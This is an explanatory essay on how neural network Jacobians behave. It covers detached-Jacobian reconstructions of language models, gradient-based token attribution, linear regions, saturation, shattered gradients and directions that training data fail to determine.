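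The singular values showed how much of the input the network discards. For patches of 1,600 pixels, most singular values were close to zero, and the directions with larger ones looked like features of the clean image. Mohan and colleagues measured the effective number of directions by summing the squared singular values. This number was roughly proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

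This explains how the error grows with the noise level σ. The total variance of the noise that passes through the network is about σ²d, so if d is proportional to 1/σ, the squared error is proportional to σ. Doubling σ then doubles the squared error, whereas it would quadruple the error of a filter that kept the same directions at every noise level.

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, studied these directions more closely. The Jacobian of a denoiser is approximately symmetric, which allows them to write the output as

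f(y) = Σ λₖ ⟨y, eₖ⟩ eₖ.

Here each eₖ is a pattern of pixels, ⟨y, eₖ⟩ is the amount of that pattern in the noisy image, and λₖ is the fraction the network keeps. In a network trained on 100,000 faces, the patterns were waves that followed the contours of the face and filled its smooth regions. The network kept less of the finer waves.

The Jacobian of an ideal denoiser equals the covariance of the possible clean images, given the noisy one, divided by σ². A large λₖ therefore means that the clean image could still vary along the corresponding eigenvector.

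The wave patterns could come from the photographs or from the network's design. To separate these explanations, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a denoiser on images of disks that differed only in horizontal position, vertical position, size and two brightness levels. At low noise, an ideal denoiser would keep only the five patterns that correspond to these differences. The network learned those five but also kept waves along the disk's edge and in the background, which let extra noise through. So the design is at least partly responsible. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports this conclusion, finding wave-like patterns in convolutional image generators but apparently not in transformers.

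Mohan and colleagues caution that their interpretations are "very local", because a small change to the image can switch units on or off and so change the weights.

### The detached Jacobian of a language model

A language model converts each input token into a vector called an embedding. It then computes an output embedding, which the unembedding matrix turns into logits. Many open-weight models have no biases in their linear layers, but their other operations don't scale the way ReLUs do. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input embeddings therefore doesn't give the output embedding.

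One reason is normalisation, which divides a vector by a measure of its size. A simple version divides by length, turning (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the input by any positive number leaves this output unchanged, so a small step along the input has no effect, and the true Jacobian times the input is zero. If we instead treat the length, 5, as a constant, the Jacobian only divides by 5, and multiplying it by the input gives (0.6, 0.8).

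Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applies this trick throughout a language model. He writes each nonlinear operation as A(x)x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input x, and differentiates only the second factor. PyTorch's `detach` method keeps the computed value of A(x) but makes automatic differentiation treat it as a constant.

Golden holds the divisor fixed in normalisation. Attention gives each token position a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, and he fixes the weights and lets the vectors vary. The activation functions in these models multiply one quantity by another that acts as a gate. For example, Swish(z) is z times the sigmoid of z, which is between 0 and 1, and Golden fixes the sigmoid. SwiGLU multiplies Swish(Wx) by Zx, where W and Z are weight matrices, and he fixes the whole Swish term and differentiates Zx.

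What remains is a chain of fixed matrices, as in a bias-free ReLU network whose active units don't change. The output embedding is a sum with one term per input token,

y = Σ Jᵢ⁺ xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i and Jᵢ⁺ is its detached Jacobian. This is an algebraic identity, so the only error comes from rounding. In Golden's first tests, the relative error was about 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers and 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers. The revised paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, used 64-bit numbers and brought it below 10⁻¹³.

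### What its singular vectors revealed

Each singular value of a matrix has a right singular vector, the input direction that the matrix stretches by that amount, and a left singular vector, the resulting output direction. Golden matched both kinds of vector to the nearest tokens in the vocabulary. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading left singular vectors matched plausible next words such as "most" and "first". The leading right singular vectors matched words from the prompt, including "bridge" and "Marin", and others with no clear connection to the prompt.

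A few singular values were much larger than the rest. Golden measures this by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, and equals 1 when only one singular value is nonzero. Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Repeating the analysis layer by layer in Qwen 3 14B gave mostly unintelligible tokens in the early layers. Related concepts such as bridges and highways were clear by layer 25, and the predicted word, "only", became prominent in later layers.

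Some of this follows from the reconstruction itself. A matrix with one dominant singular value turns almost any input into a multiple of the same output vector, and these outputs have to add up to the predicted embedding, so we should expect at least some of them to point towards likely next words. The concepts in the middle layers are more informative, because the final prediction does not determine them. But Golden identified these concepts by reading lists of tokens, and did not compare those lists with ones from other matrices that reconstruct the same output.

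### Reconstruction is not prediction

The detached Jacobian reproduces the output at the input where Golden computes it, but it is not the model's derivative there, and its slopes can have the wrong sign. At z = −2, the sigmoid is 0.119, so Swish outputs −0.238 and has a detached slope of 0.119, while its true slope is −0.091. Raising z to −1.9 lowers the output to −0.247, but the detached slope predicts a rise to −0.226. A full-gradient decomposition would use the true slope and add a bias of −0.42 to match the output at z = −2.

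Even with an exact reconstruction, we still have to choose which factor to hold fixed. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ equals 6 at (2, 3).

| Method | Slopes | Contributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold x₁ fixed | (0, 2) | (0, 6) | 6 |
| Hold x₂ fixed | (3, 0) | (6, 0) | 6 |
| True Jacobian | (3, 2) | (6, 6) | 12 |

Both detached versions reconstruct the output perfectly, but each attributes all of it to a different input. The true Jacobian gives the wrong total, but only it correctly predicts the effect of a small change in either input. The same choice arises in attention, where Golden fixes the attention weights, so the detached Jacobian leaves out a token's effect on where the model attends. A reconstruction error of 10⁻¹³ therefore confirms the algebra but can't show that the contributions are right.

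Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the exact input and would be "extremely different" a short distance away. He argues that this matters less for language models, because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens and the space between them is rarely of interest. But questions about a prompt usually concern other prompts, such as the same sentence with one word replaced, and the reconstruction gives no information about those.

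Golden did try the matrix on new inputs. He computed a detached Jacobian at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of a different prompt, and mixed the result into the model's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Gemma 3 12B, given a prompt about visiting New York, described a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". Golden takes this as evidence that the matrix captures semantic content. The evidence is weak because he reports only one example from each of three models and doesn't compare the method with simpler ways of adding the same concept. A matrix with one dominant singular value would push almost any prompt towards the same output.

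### Scoring tokens with the true Jacobian

*Jacobian Scopes* uses the true derivative and does not reconstruct the output. For each input token t, let Jₜ be the Jacobian of the output embedding with respect to that token's embedding. For a chosen direction v in the output, the token's score is ‖vᵀJₜ‖. This is the largest change along v, per unit of distance, that a small change to the token's embedding could cause. One backward pass gives the scores for every token in the prompt.

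The three versions of the method differ only in v.

| Version | Direction v | A high score means that a small change to the token can strongly affect |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | the unembedding row of a chosen word | that word's logit |
| Fisher Scope | the direction to which the predicted probabilities are most sensitive | the probabilities as a whole |
| Temperature Scope | the direction of the output embedding itself | how concentrated the probabilities are |

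Semantic Scope suits questions about a particular word. In one example, LLaMA-3.2 1B completes a description of a person's politics. The token "Columbia" has the most influence on the logit of "liberal", and "the South" has the most influence on the logit of "conservative".

Fisher Scope is useful when many next words are acceptable, as in translation. It measures the change in the whole prediction by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Because the divergence is at its minimum before any change, its gradient there is zero, and the method has to use its second derivatives. With W now standing for the unembedding matrix and p for the predicted probabilities, the second derivatives with respect to the output embedding form the matrix

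F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W.

Fisher Scope takes v to be the leading eigenvector of F, the direction in which a small step changes the probabilities most. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, this direction accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity on average. Using 256 directions improved the results only slightly and required 256 times as many backward passes.

Temperature Scope relies on the fact that lengthening the output embedding without changing its direction scales up all the logits by the same factor, which concentrates the probabilities on fewer tokens. When LLaMA-3.2 continued a series of numbers from the chaotic Lorenz system, the influential tokens were in earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one. This fits the hypothesis that language models forecast such series by finding a similar pattern earlier and copying what came next.

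To test the scores, *Jacobian Scopes* replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of token embeddings with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. The test covered six models and two datasets, one of stories and one of German-to-English translations, with 1,000 passages from each. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the best Scope caused a significantly larger fall than the better of gradient times input and integrated gradients. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better in the other.

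The gradient methods beat chance by much more than they differed from each other. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on the stories, the summary score for the fall was 0.26 for random tokens, 1.28 for gradient times input and 1.32 for Fisher Scope. The comparison also somewhat favours the Scopes, because it sets the best of three Scopes against the better of only two alternatives. Semantic Scope, which explains the same logit as gradient times input, did better than gradient times input in six combinations and worse in six. Most of the improvement therefore came from explaining the whole prediction instead of one word's logit.

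Replacing an embedding with zeros is a large change, so the Jacobian's slopes aren't guaranteed to rank tokens well in this test. They did in most cases, which is evidence that local sensitivity can be a useful guide to which tokens matter, though the test doesn't check whether the slopes predict the size of the effect. The one loss was for Gemma-3 4B on translation, where integrated gradients scored 1.34 and Fisher Scope 1.20. When the experimenters used padding tokens instead of zeros, Temperature Scope came first for that model and dataset, so the best method there depends on how one removes a token.

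## Why does the Jacobian change from one input to the next?

A trained network's Jacobian changes from one input to the next, even though its weights stay the same, because the slope of each unit's activation function depends on the unit's weighted sum. Some networks also multiply activations together, as attention does in language models, so the effect of one activation depends on the others.

### Curvature along the path

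The Hessian, H, is the matrix of a model's second derivatives. For a model with one output, the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for input i changes as input j changes. If we write the Jacobian as a column, its change between two inputs x and x′ is

J(x′) − J(x) = ∫₀¹ H(x + td) d dt, where d = x′ − x.

The change in the Jacobian from x to x′ is the integral of the second derivatives along the straight line between them. For f(x) = x³, the slope is 3x², which rises by 9, from 3 at x = 1 to 12 at x = 2. The second derivative, 6x, averages 9 over that interval, and multiplying by the interval's length of 1 gives the same rise. Using the second derivative at x = 1 instead of the average would give a rise of only 6. If the largest singular value of the Hessian never exceeds M along the line, the Jacobian changes by at most M times the distance between x and x′.

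The diagonal entries of the Hessian show how an input's slope depends on its own value. In the Madrid electricity model, for instance, the slope for temperature went from negative to positive as the weather got warmer. The other entries describe interactions, where an input's slope depends on the value of another input. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ has the Jacobian (x₂, x₁), which is (3, 2) at the point (2, 3). Raising x₁ by 3 leaves the slope for x₁ at 3 but raises the slope for x₂ from 2 to 5. Similarly, two patients with the same blood pressure can have different slopes for blood pressure because they differ in age.

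Gao and colleagues checked the link between curvature and changing slopes on single activation functions. They moved a window 0.002 wide across inputs from −10 to 10 and measured how much the slope varied among 1,001 points inside it. The variation closely followed the size of the second derivative. The slopes of Swish and GELU, two smooth functions common in language models, varied across a broad range of inputs. For ReLU, the slope varied only in a narrow range around the kink.

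### Crossing into another linear region

The Jacobian of a ReLU network changes only where units switch on or off. A linear region is a set of inputs with the same active units. The Jacobian is constant inside each region and usually jumps at the border. The network's second derivatives are therefore zero wherever they exist, and automatic differentiation returns a Hessian full of zeros even though the Jacobian can differ from one input to the next.

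The example network, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has two borders, the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0. They divide the plane into four regions, and A, B, C and D each lie in a different one. In the diagram, x₁ increases to the right, x₂ increases upwards, and the brackets contain each region's Jacobian.

```
          \                   /
            \   B: (1, 1)   /
              \           /
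                \       /
                  \   /
    D: (0, 0)       X       A: (2, 0)
                  /   \
                /       \
              /           \
            /   C: (1, −1)  \
          /                   \
```

Crossing a border adds or removes the contribution of one unit. Moving from A's region to B's switches off the second unit and removes its slopes, (1, −1), so the Jacobian goes from (2, 0) to (1, 1). The output doesn't jump at the border, so both Jacobians give the same rate of change along it, which is 2 in the direction (1, 1).

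Comparing the Jacobians only at the start and end of a path can hide much of the change. A loop around the centre of the diagram makes four crossings, each of which changes the Jacobian by a vector of length 1.41. The lengths of these changes add up to 5.66, although the net change is zero. Novak and colleagues define the curvature of a network along a path as this kind of total. Computing it requires Jacobians at many closely spaced points, so they counted the units that switched instead.

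*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives a formula for the distance to the nearest border. For each unit, we divide the absolute value of its weighted sum by the length of that sum's gradient with respect to the input, then take the smallest result. At A = (2, 1), the weighted sums are 3 and 1, and both gradients have length √2, so the distances are 2.12 and 0.71. The Jacobian at A is therefore exact for any step shorter than 0.71, in any direction. The earlier step from A to (2.1, 1.3) had length 0.32 and stayed inside the region, while the step to (2, 3) crossed the border.

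In a deeper network, the borders of first-layer units are still straight. A later unit's border can bend where it crosses an earlier unit's border, because the later unit's weighted sum changes slope there.

### How many regions do networks have?

In principle, the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) explains that this happens because the early layers map many separate neighbourhoods of the input space onto the same activations, so any border the last layer creates there appears in all of those neighbourhoods. For example, suppose a function rises linearly from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls linearly back to 0 as its input goes from 1/2 to 1. Applying it ten times in a row gives a sawtooth with 1,024 linear pieces, whose slopes alternate between 1,024 and −1,024.

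Such networks require very precise weights. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network, most of the teeth disappeared. They prove that with random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line is proportional to the number of units, which is far below the exponential maximum. Each unit's weighted sum usually crosses zero only a few times along the line, so it adds only a few borders between regions.

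To see whether training changes this, Hanin and Rolnick trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and counted regions along lines through the input space. They found about one region per unit at the start. The number fell slightly early in training, then recovered. The average distance from 10,000 random points to the nearest border stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of units, or between 0.002 and 0.008 for a network with 192 units. Some points were many orders of magnitude closer to a border than others. Their follow-up, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), found that the number of regions remained far below its maximum even on tasks where more regions would have helped.

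Later work measured how the regions depend on the task. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a network with three layers of 32 units on randomly labeled points, chosen at random from a square, and counted every region inside the square.

| Training points | Regions before training | Regions after 10,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,950 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 3,929 |
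| 1,000 | 1,153 | 2,774 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,502 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 452 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 68 |

When the number of randomly labeled points rose above 500, the number of regions fell, even though more random labels should require a more complicated function. With 10,000 points, the network failed to form a useful boundary between the classes. A small number of regions can therefore mean either that the task is simple or that the network has failed to learn it. Random labels are an extreme case. On an ordinary task with two crescent-shaped classes, the regions became finer during training.

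Qi and colleagues also trained three-layer networks to copy functions made of a known number of straight pieces. For four pieces, the theory shows only that a network needs at least two units, but training needed 108 units to succeed reliably. For 24 or 32 pieces, training never succeeded, even with 192 units. So the theoretical maximum number of pieces is a poor guide to how much a trained network's Jacobian will vary.

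### Where the borders lie

Linear regions vary in width. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, measured a region's width by the radius of the largest ball that fits inside it. In MNIST networks with three layers of 1,024 units, regions on the boundary between two classes were usually narrower than regions containing test images. The Jacobian may therefore change over shorter distances around borderline cases, which are often the ones people want explained.

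The widths also depended on the training method. Batch normalisation produced the narrowest regions, and dropout mainly narrowed those near class boundaries. All the networks classified between 97.5% and 98.3% of test images correctly, so two models with almost the same accuracy can have Jacobians that remain valid over quite different distances. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) plots all the regions of small networks and reports clusters of tiny regions in networks trained on a function chosen to encourage overfitting.

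Training for longer can move the borders. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) found that late in training, regions became concentrated near the boundary between classes and sparser elsewhere. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, reproduced the late drop in density around the data in a network trained on 1,000 MNIST images. At about the same time, the average size of the gradient fell, and the network's answers became harder to change with small, deliberately chosen edits to the image. Hanin and Rolnick did not see this drop, but they trained for only about 20 passes through the data, and it comes much later.

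Patel and Montúfar explain why density and gradient size can fall together. They add a little random noise to each unit's bias and calculate the average density of borders around the data. A unit contributes most to this density where its weighted sum is close to zero and changes quickly with the input. Smaller gradients inside the network therefore tend to produce both fewer borders and a smaller Jacobian. They prove bounds connecting the two quantities, but in some of their experiments the relationship was more complicated.

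### Many crossings can make little difference

The number of borders crossed between two inputs doesn't measure how much the Jacobian changes, because some borders change it very little. Adding 0.01 × ReLU(x − 1) to a function creates a border at x = 1 but changes the slope there by only 0.01. Zhang and Wu found that the gradient in one region was closely related to the gradients in the surrounding regions. A Jacobian computed at one input can therefore remain approximately correct well outside that input's region.

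In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) compared the number of linear regions with a measure of nonlinearity. They followed the network's output along a line between two data points and measured the area between that output and a straight line joining its two ends. They tested image classifiers of increasing width, trained on photographs of which 20% had incorrect labels. The number of regions kept growing with width, but the area grew only at first and then shrank in the widest networks. These networks therefore behaved more linearly between data points despite having more regions, and they also made fewer errors on new images.

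### Saturation

An activation function saturates when its output levels off and its slope approaches zero. For the sigmoid, which turns a logit into a probability p, the slope p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at a logit of 0 to about 0.0025 at a logit of 6. Two patients with the same logit slopes can therefore have probability slopes that differ a hundredfold.

A sigmoid at the output multiplies all the slopes by the same number, so their ranking doesn't change. Saturation inside the network can change the ranking, because it affects some units more than others. Suppose a network adds two sigmoids, one for each input. At (0, 6) its slopes are (0.25, 0.0025), so the first input matters a hundred times more than the second. At (6, 0) the two slopes are swapped. In small networks with smooth activation functions, Moon found that saturation weakened the dominant pattern of activity linking inputs to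 outputs and moved it to different units.

A softmax over several classes can even reverse the sign of a Jacobian entry from one input to the next. The slope of class i's probability is pᵢ times the amount by which the slope of its logit exceeds the probability-weighted average slope of all the logits. Suppose raising an input by one unit raises the logits of three classes by 1, 2 and 0.

| Probabilities of the three classes | Average logit slope | Slope of the first probability |
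|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.25 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 |

Both rows have the same logit slopes and the same probability for the first class. But increasing the input lowers that probability when the second class has most of the remaining probability, and raises it when the third class does.

Novak and colleagues used saturation to explain why the size of the Jacobian varied between test images. They showed that the length of the gradient of the correct class's probability p is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), assuming that the logits' gradients have similar lengths for all classes and images. With ten classes, their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of only 1.34. Their measurements on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs followed the predicted curve.

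The gradient is small both when the network is confidently right and when it is confidently wrong, because p(1 − p) is the same at p = 0.999 and p = 0.001. Some misclassified images had Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones, but most images with the largest norms were misclassified. So although a large norm is a useful warning that a prediction may be wrong, a small norm isn't evidence that it is correct.

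### Near the data and away from them

Novak and colleagues also compared how a network behaves near its training data and away from it. They trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times from different starting points and followed three closed paths through the space of possible images. One path passed through three training images of different digits, another passed through three training images of the same digit, and the third was random and almost certainly did not pass near any real image.

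The Jacobian norm dropped sharply near the training images and stayed roughly constant along the random path. It was also lower between images of the same digit than between images of different digits. A blend of two 3s usually still looks like a 3, but a blend of a 3 and a 7 often doesn't look like any real digit.

Softmax saturation could explain part of the drop in the Jacobian norm near the training images, because the norm was computed for the output probabilities and a network is usually confident about its training images. But ReLUs also switched on or off less often near those images. The softmax doesn't affect which ReLUs are active, so the network before the softmax must have been closer to linear there. This evidence comes from fully connected image classifiers, and Novak and colleagues warn against assuming the same pattern in tasks such as weather forecasting, where the correct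 answer may be sensitive to small changes in the input.

The Jacobian's variation between inputs matters for explanation methods that replace pixels or words with blanks. The altered input may be far from any real one, where the model's Jacobian can be much larger and the training data do little to determine it.

### Depth

The Jacobian of a deep network is a product of the layers' slopes, so differences between inputs can compound. If the slopes in each of ten layers are 10% larger at one input than at another, their product is 2.6 times as large. The signs also multiply. In the sawtooth, each of the ten steps multiplies the slope by 2 or −2, so two inputs a thousandth apart can have slopes of 1,024 and −1,024.

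In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied this effect in networks with random weights. Their simplest networks had one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. The researchers computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2 and measured the correlation between slopes at different inputs.

In a network with one hidden layer, the slope changed gradually, like a random walk, because moving to the next input switched only a few units on or off. With 24 layers, the slope looked like white noise, and its value at one input gave almost no information about its value at the next. In a 50-layer network with skip connections, the slope's behavior fell between the two.

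The gradient is a sum over all the routes through the network that pass only through active units. When the weights are random and independent, the gradients at two inputs are correlated only through the routes that are active for both. If half the units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both, then half of the units active for one input are also active for the other, so each additional layer halves the share of routes in common. After L layers the correlation is 1/2ᴸ, or about 0.001 after ten layers.

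Skip connections add routes that bypass a layer and are active for every input. On their own, they change the correlation after L layers to (3/4)ᴸ, which still falls exponentially and is 0.056 after ten layers. With batch normalisation as well, the correlation falls much more slowly, in proportion to 1/√L. When what each layer adds to its input is scaled by a factor β, the predicted correlation after 100 layers is 0.1 with β = 1 and 0.7 with β = 0.1. A smaller β keeps more of the signal on the skip connections, which are linear.

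In networks without skip connections, batch normalisation made the shattering worse. Without it, most units in the 50th layer were either always active or always inactive, whatever the input, so they behaved linearly. Batch normalisation made most units active for about half the inputs. This uses the nonlinearity more fully, but it also means that different inputs activate different sets of units.

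The formula 1/2ᴸ applies to inputs whose patterns of active units are unrelated. Two almost identical inputs share nearly all their active units, so their gradients can remain similar even in a deep network. The theorems also describe networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce shattering. Zhang and Wu found that neighbouring regions have related gradients in trained networks, which fits this expectation, but those networks had only three hidden layers and can't show what happens in one with 50.

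Some evidence suggests that shattering makes deep networks harder to train. Balduzzi and colleagues designed initial weights that make a network exactly linear, so every input has the same Jacobian before training. On CIFAR-10, networks of up to 198 layers with these weights did about as well as networks with skip connections. An ordinary ReLU network of that depth did worse than a linear model, which classified 40% of images correctly. Shattered gradients also cancel when averaged. Over batches of 256 images, the average gradient shrank much faster with depth in networks without skip connections than in networks with them.

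### Context and attention

In a language model, the effect of changing one token's activation depends on the other tokens in the prompt. Attention is the most direct reason. It gives each token a score, uses a softmax to turn the scores into weights aⱼ that sum to 1, and returns a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. If each vector is a single number vⱼ, the output is o = Σ aⱼvⱼ, and its slopes are

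∂o/∂vⱼ = aⱼ and ∂o/∂sⱼ = aⱼ(vⱼ − o),

where sⱼ is the token's score. A change in a token's activation usually alters both its value and its score, so both slopes contribute to the Jacobian.

The slope for the value depends on how much attention the other tokens receive. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so each has a weight of 0.5. Adding a third token with eight times the weight of either one reduces each of their weights to 0.1. Changing the first token's value now has a fifth of the effect it had before, even though the token itself is the same.

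The slope for the score depends on the other tokens' values, and it can change sign. In the earlier example, two tokens have equal weights. If the first has a value of 1 and the second has a value of 0, the output is 0.5, and the slope for the first token's score is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. If the second has a value of 3 instead, the output is 2 and the slope is 0.5 × (1 − 2) = −0.5, so more attention to the first token now lowers the output instead of raising it.

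Attention can also saturate. When one of two tokens has 99.9% of the weight, aⱼ(vⱼ − o) is about 0.001 times the difference between their values, so a small change in either score has almost no effect. A larger change could move the attention to the other token, but the Jacobian would not show this.

Attention scores also make the Jacobian depend on context. A score is the dot product of a vector from the attending token and a vector from the token it attends to, so the effect of changing one vector is proportional to the other. A transformer's Jacobian would therefore vary between prompts even if all its activation functions were linear. Replacing a single word can change the slopes for every other word in the prompt.

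### Changes of size, direction and sign

Two inputs can have gradients that differ only in length, as happens when one output is more saturated than the other. The features rank in the same order in both gradients, so an explanation of either case alone is still valid, but comparisons between the cases can mislead. A feature's slope may be 100 times smaller for a patient at a logit of 6 than for one at a logit of 0, and an analyst might conclude that the model doesn't use that feature for the first patient. An average over patients would also give far more weight to those near even odds than to the rest. If the output sigmoid is the only cause, differentiating the logits instead of the probabilities avoids both problems.

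A change of direction alters the relative sizes of the slopes, so it undermines claims about which features matter most. In the two-sigmoid network, the feature with the larger slope at (0, 6) has the smaller slope at (6, 0). Both slopes are positive at both points, so advice to raise either feature would still be correct.

When a slope changes sign between inputs, advice to raise or lower that feature is right for one input and wrong for the other, and the slopes can cancel in an average. A slope can change sign even when the gradient's direction barely changes. The gradients (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05) are less than 6 degrees apart, but raising the second feature increases the output in the first case and decreases it in the second. The gradients (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) are 79 degrees apart, but all their slopes are positive. Saliency maps that show absolute slopes hide every change of sign,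 which makes the model look more consistent across inputs than it is.

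## Which parts of a Jacobian do the training data leave undetermined?

Two networks trained on the same data can make identical predictions on every example and still have different Jacobians at the same input. If the data never vary in a particular direction, a wrong slope in that direction doesn't increase the training error.

### Three models that fit the same data

Suppose someone measures a length twice and records the results as x₁ and x₂. The two are equal in every row of the dataset, and the correct output is twice the length. Three linear models fit these data perfectly.

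| Model | Jacobian | Slope along (1, 1) | Output at (3, 3) | Output at (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | (2, 0) | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2x₂ | (0, 2) | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 100x₁ − 98x₂ | (100, −98) | 2 | 6 | −92 |

All three models have the same slope along (1, 1), which is the change in the output when both inputs rise by one. They differ in which input matters and in whether raising x₂ raises or lowers the output. Each Jacobian correctly describes its own model, but the models' predictions differ only at points such as (3, 4), which the data never include.

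Each Jacobian is (1, 1) plus a multiple of (1, −1), where the multiples are 1, −1 and 99. The data determine only the first part. Projecting each Jacobian onto the direction of the data removes the second part and leaves (1, 1) for all three models.

Projection gives the models the same Jacobian but doesn't show which model is right. If the real process depends only on x₁, increasing x₁ alone by 1 raises the output by 2, but the projected Jacobian predicts a rise of 1. The result also depends on the units. If x₁ is in metres and x₂ is in centimetres, the data lie along (1, 100), and projecting the Jacobian of 2x₁ gives slopes of about 0.0002 per metre for x₁ and 0.02 per centimetre for x₂. The second slope equals 2 per metre, so projection moves almost all of the effect to an input the model doesn't use.

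The data don't determine the multiple of (1, −1), so in a linear model trained by gradient descent, it depends on the starting weights. Each training step changes the weights by a multiple of the input, and every input here is a multiple of (1, 1), so both weights always change by the same amount. Weights that start at (0.3, −0.5) end at (1.4, 0.6), and weights that start at (−0.5, 0.3) end at (0.6, 1.4). Which input looks more important therefore depends on the random seed. A small penalty on large weights would bring the weights of both models close to (1, 1).

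### Correlated inputs and curved data

Inputs are often strongly correlated, though rarely identical. Suppose two standardised inputs have a correlation of 0.99. The variance of the data is then 1.99 along (1, 1) and 0.01 along (1, −1). In a linear regression, the standard error of a slope is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the data in that direction, so the slope along (1, −1) is about 14 times as uncertain as the slope along (1, 1). The models 2x₁ and 2x₂ make slightly different predictions, but the variance of the difference is only 2% of the variance of the output, so a modest amount of noise can hide it.

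The undetermined direction can also change from point to point. Real data usually occupy a thin, curved part of the input space, called the data manifold. At each point, some directions run along the manifold (tangent directions) and others leave it (off-manifold directions). In a medical dataset with height, weight and body mass index, for example, raising weight while holding the other two fixed leads off the manifold. A network still has a slope in that direction, even though no patient could change in that way.

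Suppose the data lie on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1. The functions f = x₁ and g = x₁(x₁² + x₂²) are equal everywhere on the circle. At (1, 0), their Jacobians are (1, 0) and (3, 0), but both functions have a slope of zero along the tangent direction (0, 1). At (0, 1), both have a slope of 1 along the tangent direction (1, 0). Their slopes along the circle are equal at every point, but their slopes in directions that leave the circle can differ.

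A finite dataset doesn't strictly determine even the tangent slopes, because a function can pass through every training point and oscillate between them. In practice, tangent slopes are reliable only where training points are dense and the model is reasonably smooth.

### Satellite measurements

Satellites measure radiation at several wavelengths, and the measurements are correlated because they come from the same surface and atmosphere. Aires, Prigent and Rossow (2004), in *Neural network uncertainty assessment using Bayesian statistics*, examined how this correlation affects the Jacobian of a network that estimates surface temperature, microwave emissivity and water vapour over land. They noted that researchers had studied errors in such networks' outputs closely but had given almost no attention to errors in their internal dependencies.

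One study estimated a probability distribution over the weights that fit the data, rather than relying on a single set of trained weights. It then drew many sets of weights from that distribution (Monte Carlo sampling) to find how much the Jacobian varies among them. If networks that fit about equally well have very different slopes, the data haven't determined those slopes.

Their remedy uses principal component analysis, which replaces correlated inputs with uncorrelated combinations, ordered by how much each varies. In the example with two identical lengths, the first combination is (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and the second, (x₁ − x₂)/√2, is always zero. If we train a model on the first combination alone and convert its slope back to the original inputs, we get (1, 1), as projection does. With real data, the analyst has to decide how little a combination must vary to be dropped. Because this decision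 ignores the output, the analyst may drop a combination that varies little but has a real effect.

Weather forecasters face this problem because they use Jacobians to correct the starting state of a forecast. A physical model predicts what a satellite should observe, and its Jacobian shows how to change temperature or humidity to bring the prediction closer to the observation. Neural networks can imitate the physical model with less computation, but their Jacobians have to be right too. *Evaluation of the Jacobians of Infrared Radiation Models for Variational Data Assimilation* found that NeuroFlux, a neural network for calculating radiation, had accurate outputs but needed better sensitivity to water vapour. The errors in its derivatives looked random, so the paper considered NeuroFlux usable with a single mean Jacobian.

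In *Probabilistic Emulation of the Community Radiative Transfer Model Using Machine Learning*, Howard, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained a network to imitate a physical model used for weather satellites. The network has 1,166 inputs, most of which describe the atmosphere at 127 pressure levels. Its typical error was 0.3 K across all ten channels, and below 0.1 K for nine of them under clear skies. They then compared its slopes for water vapour with those of the physical model, a correct reference that most applications lack. The slopes matched fairly well in the lower atmosphere but diverged significantly above the 200 hPa pressure level, roughly 12 km up. Water vapour hardly varies there in the training data, so the network could learn little about its effect.

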